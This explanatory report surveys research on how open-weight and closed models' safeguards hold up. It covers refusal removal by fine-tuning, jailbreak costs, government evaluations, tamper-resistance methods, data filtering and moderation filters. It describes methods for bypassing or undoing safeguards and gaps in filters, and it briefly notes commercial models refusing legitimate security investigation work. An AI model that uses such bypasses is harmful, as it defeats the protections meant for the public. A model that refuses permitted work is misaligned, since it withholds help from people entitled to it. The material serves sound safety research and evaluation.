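The gap widened with model size. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% in the one with 405 billion. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both, the gap would be 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. Larger models answer more accurately once they stop refusing, so the gap can widen even if their refusals are no easier to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

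Tests of intact models barely show this growth. Before removal, effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for most of the Llama models, because refusal and knowledge both improved with size. A developer that tests only the version it intends to release could conclude that its largest model is no more dangerous than its smallest.

A model that knew nothing would still score 0.24 on this measure at 95% compliance, because it would guess a quarter of the four-option questions correctly. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes that the model answers harmful questions as accurately as the harmless stand-ins, and the researchers warn that the score overstates the danger if it doesn't. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Suppressing the refusal direction had no material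 effect on those answers.

### How long experts need

Neither of these studies tested a closed model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared open-weight and closed models directly by measuring how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the team found such a jailbreak for every system it tested.

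Open-weight models took much less time to jailbreak than well-defended closed ones. But some closed systems were about as quick to jailbreak as the open-weight models, either because their providers had invested less in defence or because they had guarded the requested subject less closely. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and the expert effort needed to find a jailbreak there rose about 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart. Outside biology, UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily.

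The institute attributes these differences mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A closed model's advantage therefore depends on the safeguards its provider builds.

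FAR.AI, the non-profit where Dombrowski and colleagues work, found a similar split among closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses identical tests on four models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the researchers estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000.

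*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of the open-weight, 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing. That is close to the price of breaking the two weaker closed systems, but the $200 paid for the computing to alter one older model, while FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak. Someone who has altered an open-weight model can also post the result, letting others download for free a model without refusals. Jailbreaks spread freely as well, but a closed provider can block one after learning of it.

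### GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact

In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, compared the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with those of American closed models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, with its trained refusals intact and no filters added. The American models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, ran with the same filters they have in public use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) therefore compares whole systems. It fairly represents what an attacker would face in each case, but it cannot show whether the American companies' safety training is better than Z.ai's.

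GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that asked for help with cyberattacks and stated a malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to work as an agent, taking many steps on its own, and build a working attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

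It is debatable whether a model should refuse these tasks, because they lacked the openly malicious framing of the 30 requests and security researchers do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during a break-in at the company because commercial models had blocked its investigators. Still, the result shows that GLM-5.2's refusals depend on stated intent, which an attacker can leave out.

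In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test on it. CAISI and SaferAI used different tasks, which may explain why GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's biology questions but none of SaferAI's.

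CAISI describes its results as a lower bound because it tried to misuse GLM-5.2 only through prompts. Anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the model or suppress its refusals by other means. The caveat about weights does not apply to the American systems, though a better jailbreak than the 30 public ones could still raise their figures.

### Kimi K3 and the switched-off filters

Later that month, the two governments' institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the date by which the company planned to publish its weights. This time they ran the American closed models with their filters off, to measure each model's full ability. The figures in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore compare ability and cannot be compared directly with the GLM-5.2 safeguard results.

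One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The testers estimate that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

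The other test used 41 known flaws in the same Chrome software. The most capable American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports much the same for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past those refusals.

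The best closed models were considerably better at hacking than Kimi K3, but the testers had switched off the closed models' filters. A member of the public who tried the simulated attack with one of those models would face the filters, while someone using Kimi K3 could expect little resistance. The assessment doesn't show which person would get further, because nobody ran the closed models on that network with their filters on.

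The safeguards in each test were as follows:

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues | Tampered with | None tested |
| Safety gap, by Dombrowski and colleagues | Intact, then tampered with | None tested |
| GLM-5.2 safeguards, by CAISI | Refusals intact, no filters | Filters on |
| Kimi K3 cyber ability, by UK AISI and CAISI | Safeguards did not block the tasks | Filters off |

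A low rate of compliance with direct requests can also be misleading. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3's successor on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model complied with 0.3% of the requests when asked directly, which makes it look like one of the safest available. With a simple bypass that was the same for every request, it complied with up to 99.4%.

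### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

The clearest evidence against a sharp line between open and closed models comes from fine-tuning services, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private version of its model on them. *Illusory Safety* (FAR.AI, 2025) compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning undermined the safeguards of all four models, even though the closed services had extra protections, including restrictions on training data.

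So the weakness lies in trained refusal itself, and a provider that sells fine-tuning exposes its model to some of the same tampering as a developer that publishes weights. UK AISI also warns that fine-tuning services can add vulnerabilities that are hard to mitigate. But the models in the FAR.AI study date from early 2025 or before, and providers may have improved their checks since. A provider can also choose not to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models, as Anthropic did when it offered it for Claude 3 Haiku but not for the larger Claude 3 models.

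Toh and Jain argue that a closed provider still has an advantage because it can detect abuse and revoke access to the altered model. They are making a policy argument and don't measure how often providers detect abuse. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people designed training data to weaken a closed model without triggering the provider's checks. Revoking access is more dependable than detection, because the provider can do it even if it learns of the problem late.

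### From a compliant answer to real harm

Nearly all of these figures measure how often a model helps, or how detailed its help looks. UK AISI cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it. CAISI's biology test also graded compliance and detail but not accuracy. The simulated corporate network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alert, so completing the attack on it is easier than breaking into a well-protected company.

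A model can also comply with every request and still give little help to someone misusing it. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and they still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. The safety gap implies that removing refusals matters more when a model contains more knowledge, so the figures for older and smaller models are weak evidence of the danger from the largest ones.

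Studies of what people achieve with a model's help come closer to measuring harm. UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses, a procedure with legitimate and dangerous uses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a hypothetical 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. Carrying out a protocol also takes equipment, materials and skill. The study compared having a model with not having one, so it shows why access to a capable model could matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of open weights.

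Developers can try to reduce a model's ability to help with misuse as well as its willingness. Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). FAR.AI's 99.4% figure doesn't show whether this worked, because it measures how often the model helped, not how far an attacker could get with that help.

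## Can safeguards be built into the weights so that they last?

Reducing a model's dangerous abilities, as Moonshot tried to do, puts the safeguard in the weights, where a user cannot simply switch it off. But Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make tampering harder. Researchers have tried to do this by training models against simulated tampering, extending refusal beyond the opening words of a reply, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

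### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as trained refusal or suppressed knowledge of a dangerous subject. Training then repeats two nested loops:

1. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for several steps, as an attacker would. Each attack comes from a set the developers chose in advance.
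2. The outer loop measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while also penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the set of attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, and L_retain is high when the unattacked model has lost ability. The two λ values set how much each term counts.

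Suppose one version of a model has an L_TR of 2.0 and an L_retain of 1.0, and another has 0.5 and 1.2. If both λ values are 1, the totals are 3.0 and 1.7, so training favours the second version, which is harder to tamper with but slightly less capable. If λ_retain is raised to 10 and the other stays at 1, the totals are 12.0 and 12.5, and training favours the first. In setting the λ values, the developer chooses how much capability to give up for tamper resistance.

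Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the result of an attack may not be feasible, because the calculation would have to pass back through every simulated step. TAR approximates this calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It measures the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

The defense depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to maximize the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept training would still have succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, which means that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over many possible next words. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next word, and ln 4, or about 1.39, when it splits its probability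 equally among four words. With this version, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any step.

Earlier safeguards did badly on the same tests. One cut a model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 33.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 60.1% on average. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 28 attacks and reported that it resisted fine-tuning for as many as 5,000 steps.

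### What outside testers found

Other researchers could not reproduce that durability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published tests of tamper-resistant models and concluded that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. They left TAR out of their own experiments, partly because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated subjects. Hossain and colleagues also found that their TAR model had lost more than half its score on general knowledge before anyone attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in August 2025 that attackers could undo current methods of this kind in minutes with dozens of training examples.

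Part of the gap may come from how the two sides count success. Tamirisa and colleagues' headline comparison with other defences averages the results of many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that TAR made models harder to tamper with, but that the same attack could fail on one run and succeed on another. That inconsistency favours attackers because they can try again. If an attack worked on one run in five and the runs were independent, ten runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

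The simulated attacks in TAR's inner loop are also all fine-tuning attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried simpler attacks on models protected by TAR or a similar defence. The rate of harmful answers rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They propose including one of these simpler attacks in the safeguard's training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%, a modest reduction compared with the highest rates.

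A similar defence, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It trains the model so that the gradient for harmful text points in roughly the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary text. A training step that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else. This could deter someone who needs to teach the model something new. But as Kuo and colleagues argue, an attacker who only wants to get the model to reveal what it already knows may not need to train it.

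### Refusal that reaches further into the reply

Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a natural remedy is to train the later tokens too. Qi and colleagues did this by training on replies that start to give a harmful answer and then break off to refuse.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured how far this protection reaches by giving models the beginning of a harmful reply and checking whether they went on to refuse. With 500 tokens already written, an ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B refused in at most 1.3% of tests on any of four sets of requests, while a version with deeper alignment refused in 47% to 61%. But refusal became less frequent as the harmful text got longer, and the deeply aligned models refused about 40% of the time on average at 500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that Zhang and colleagues describe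 as strongly aligned in this sense, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. They conclude that deeper training mainly moves the point of failure further into the reply.

Their own solution periodically checks the model's internal activations as it writes a reply, and stops the reply if they show signs of harmful content. The best version refused in nearly 100% of tests with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, and cut the success rate of several well-known jailbreaks from over 50% to below 3%. It still worked after the underlying model was fine-tuned further, which suggests that internal signs of harm can persist even when the model no longer refuses. But the check runs alongside the model, so users with their own copy of the weights can leave it out, as they can with any filter.

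Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, instead changed the order of the training examples. Their starting point was preference training, in which a model sees a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and learns to favour the safe one. They sorted the examples by how close the untrained model's own answer was to each of the two:

margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

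If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, the margin is 0.3, and the example is easy because the model already leans towards the safe answer. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the example is hard. Training moved from easy examples to hard ones in three stages.

Compared with ordinary preference training, this method reduced the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five jailbreaks by 16.5 points, averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models hardly ever refused harmless requests and kept their general abilities. The safety training also affected more than the first few tokens of a reply, although the method uses no examples of replies that start to comply and then refuse.

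Kumar and colleagues found serious faults in the data that developers commonly use for such training. In one popular collection, the answer marked as preferable was unsafe in 82.2% of cases. In another, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. They cleaned the data before comparing methods, so the improvement they report is in addition to any benefit from the cleaning.

Deeper alignment helps against jailbreaks because a jailbreak can't change the weights. If the model can start refusing at many points in a reply, an attacker has to get past all of them. Someone who can change the weights doesn't have to, since fine-tuning can alter the model's behaviour late in a reply as well as at the start. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the safeguards in Qi and colleagues' more deeply aligned model. Kumar and colleagues' experiments began with publicly available versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi from which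 someone had already removed the refusals.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it, which should take more work than removing a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biological threats.

The researchers needed to search hundreds of millions of documents without using much computing power, so they first checked them against a keyword list. More than 90% passed and were not checked further. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which roughly halved the deletions there. The whole filtering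 process used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues checked what the models had learned with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on this test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no apparent loss.

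The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data, which can erode trained refusal, did not give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations when it processes a dangerous subject.

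The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the text a user gave them. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information for the model could also read it directly, so the model may add little. They also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

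Anthropic has tested filtering for a wider range of weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance. For example, if guessing would score 25% and an unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered model would lose a third of the 30-point difference and score 45%. Filtering preserved the model's useful abilities but left much of its harmful knowledge in place.

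### The weaker result for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with tools built for GPT-4o, which targeted hazardous biological knowledge in particular. It also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After refusals were removed from both models so that the scores would reflect knowledge, the two performed about equally well on biology.

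Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, but the comparison is better evidence about halving the biology data than about filtering in general. A model trained on half as many documents about a subject may still learn all the main facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another did not.

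### Cheap to reverse when the data is public

The most direct recent test of durability comes from protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn to predict words. Developers usually publish their weights, and some have left data on viruses out of the training set as a precaution. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes used this filtering to justify an open release.

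In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study carried out with the institute. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, removing different amounts of viral data from the pretraining data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect proteins, and were scored by how closely their ranking matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

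On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 between the smallest size and the largest. The score of models trained without proteins labelled as viral rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement. Filtering therefore became more effective as the models grew and did little harm to their legitimate uses, although a single family of viruses accounted for most of the effect.

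Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored nearly all the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The institute's summary calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The cost of recovery rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues say it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so the trend needs confirming. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

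Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 at current prices, assuming the attacker already has suitable data. So the computing for even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning costs very little. O'Brien and colleagues had similarly noted that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at small extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. The collection of relatively harmless material and accompanying questions used in their tests had cost its creators more than $200,000 to build. Truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble because it takes rarer expertise. This barrier was almost absent in the protein study because most of the relevant sequences are public. How well filtering lasts may therefore depend less on the model than on whether an attacker can get the data the developer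 left out. Maiwald and colleagues accordingly suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves.

Filtering training data can also leave harmful knowledge in a model. The data company Scale and several partners found that such knowledge may persist in the inner layers of biology models trained on filtered data. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative in which training confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer removes before release. The developer could then keep a complete version for trusted users and publish the reduced one.

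### Why filtering suits some dangers better than others

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model that has never read about a specialised laboratory technique is unlikely to work out its details. Li, Tang and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes reconstruct a missing fact from related ones, so a developer may have to remove the surrounding subject too. That is easier for a narrow scientific field than for everyday knowledge.

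Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests differ from technical knowledge, because a model needs no specialised facts to be rude or to say yes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Earlier studies had found that such filtering could make a model more vulnerable to some jailbreaks after safety training. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to recognise and reject it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explanation applies to harmful behaviour but not to technical knowledge. That distinction fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly.

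Filtering is harder still for security work, because defenders and attackers use much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering helps with such skills. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks mostly because of poor time management, clumsy use of tools or giving up too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge. If hacking ability depends largely on general competence at long tasks, a developer has no separate set of documents to delete.

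### Testing a model as if its safeguards had failed

A developer who cannot rely on any of these safeguards can instead estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could train an existing model much further but could not build an equally good one from scratch. The researchers played that role themselves, using OpenAI's own training tools.

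OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. It then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

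In biology, the altered model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the threshold. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level security challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

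On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. That strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, but other limits weaken it. The training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and the researchers did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker with more time or better ideas might get further, so the test gives a lower bound on the worst case.

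Comparing a model only with its rivals has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If each new release scores three points higher than the best available model, each increase looks small, but ten releases add up to 30 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit. OpenAI had one, but open models may not stay below it for long. In July 2025, a month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology as a precaution. Open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones, so newer open-weight models could exceed the same limit.

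Such testing was rare when OpenAI did it. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that developers of leading open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing a crucial step before an open release, and lists audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data among the most important measures. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that these tests also cover attacks through prompts and internal activations, which take fewer resources than fine-tuning and have defeated defences designed for it. If a model proves too dangerous without its safeguards, the developer can still offer it as a closed model.

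## How does a moderation API work as a second layer?

A company that runs a closed or open-weight model on its own servers can check the model's inputs and outputs with a moderation API or a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The main model's trained refusals are the first layer of protection, and this filter is the second. How much protection the filter adds depends on its accuracy and on how often it makes the same mistakes as the main model.

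### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a shop's customer-service assistant how to shoplift. The shop's software first sends the message to a moderation service. OpenAI's service returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories of harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. OpenAI's guide lists "how to shoplift" as an example of the "illicit" category, so the score for that category should be high. The software can then block the message, or let it through and keep a record.

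If the message goes through, the model writes a reply, which may be a refusal. The software sends the reply to the moderation service before the customer sees it. Depending on the result, the software can show the reply, replace it with a standard message or hold it for a person to review. It can also track flags on the customer's account and restrict the account after several.

The service only supplies the scores, so the shop makes these decisions. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as "signals", not as automatic blocks. A refusal that discusses the harmful subject can trigger a flag, so software that blocked every flagged reply would sometimes block refusals.

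Meta's model card for its guard model Llama Guard 4, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, compares input and output checks, which developers can use together. An input check catches a harmful request before the model processes it. An output check lets the model respond first and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced harmful replies more than output checks did, but they also made the system refuse more often.

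OpenAI also lets developers request a reply and its moderation scores in a single call. The model writes the reply regardless of the input's scores, so the software has to hold the reply back until it has checked the scores. If the moderation check fails to run, the call returns an error in place of the scores. Software that treats a missing score as safe has no filter until the service recovers.

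### Scores and thresholds

Developers turn scores into decisions by setting thresholds, which can differ by category. A developer might flag anything that scores above 0.7 for violence. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A film archive would probably allow that image, while a children's app would not.

Lowering a threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for their guard model, GGuard, in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*. At a threshold of 0.30, GGuard caught 90% of unsafe prompts but blocked 31.3% of safe ones. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced the share of safe prompts blocked to 8.3% but let 35.2% of unsafe prompts through.

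A threshold can also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, and warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. A company that runs its own copy of a guard model faces this problem only when it chooses to install a new version.

Some guard models return text. Llama Guard, for example, returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories violated. Software built on it may therefore receive no score, as in the version Mozilla.ai documents in *Llama Guard*. But Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes scoring content by the probability that the answer begins with "unsafe". Anyone running the model can then set a threshold as usual.

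### Replies that appear as the model writes them

Chat services often stream a reply, showing each part as the model writes it. The moderation scores that OpenAI returns with a reply arrive only once the reply is complete. By then, the user may have read any harmful part.

The software can withhold the reply until the check is finished, but the user then has to wait. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 600-token reply takes 12 seconds. The software could instead check and release the reply in sections of 100 tokens, so that the first section appears after about two seconds plus the time for the check. But an early section may look harmless until later ones change its meaning. If the software streams everything and checks afterwards, it can still delete the reply or act against the account, but the user may already have read it.

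According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step during generation and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some other cases, it runs a slower check in the background so users don't have to wait, and intervenes if the check finds something unsafe.

### Fixed categories and written policies

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, and its current model, omni-moderation-latest, accepts text and images but not audio. Seven of its 13 categories, covering harassment, hate, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. An image sent without text scores zero in those categories because the model does not check images for them.

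A conventional moderation classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a policy. It infers the rules from those labels rather than reading the policy itself. This lets it run quickly and with little compute, but it has to be retrained when the rules change.

Llama Guard 4, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes as the company's latest safeguard model, is more flexible. Developers send it a list of categories with each conversation they want checked, and they can rewrite the descriptions of the 14 standard categories. When it checks a reply, it also reads the user's message for context. It can judge text alone or text with images, but Meta didn't design it to judge images alone. Meta optimised it for English. The model has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor.

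OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further by classifying content against a complete policy that the developer writes. It returns a decision along with its reasoning about how the policy applies. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find reviews that look fake. OpenAI released it in October 2025 as a research preview with public weights, in versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

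This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. The written reasoning can also contain errors or depart from the policy, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). When OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and required a correct answer on all of them, the larger version succeeded on 46.3% of items, the smaller on 43.6%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%. These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right 44% of the time, if its errors were independent.

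| | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Text and images | Text, or text with images | Text |
| Categories | 13, fixed by OpenAI | 14 by default | Defined by the developer's policy |
| What the developer can change | Thresholds and responses to a flag | Category descriptions | The whole policy |
| Result | Flags and scores | Safe or unsafe, with category codes | A decision with written reasoning |
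| Where it runs | OpenAI's servers | The operator's servers or a host's | The operator's servers or a host's |

A hosted moderation service has to receive text to classify it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model to keep patient records in-house would lose that benefit if it sent every message to OpenAI for moderation. It could keep the records private by running Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on its own servers. Meta also offers a hosted version of Llama Guard, and Meta's *Moderations* describes how it checks both user messages and model replies.

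### How accurate the filters are

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems for detecting harmful content and attacks. None of the three works for a company that sells such systems. They tested input moderation on 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless prompts, and output moderation on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies. The table gives the results for the services described above and for Qwen3Guard, an open-weight guard model that did better than all of those services.

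| Filter | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |

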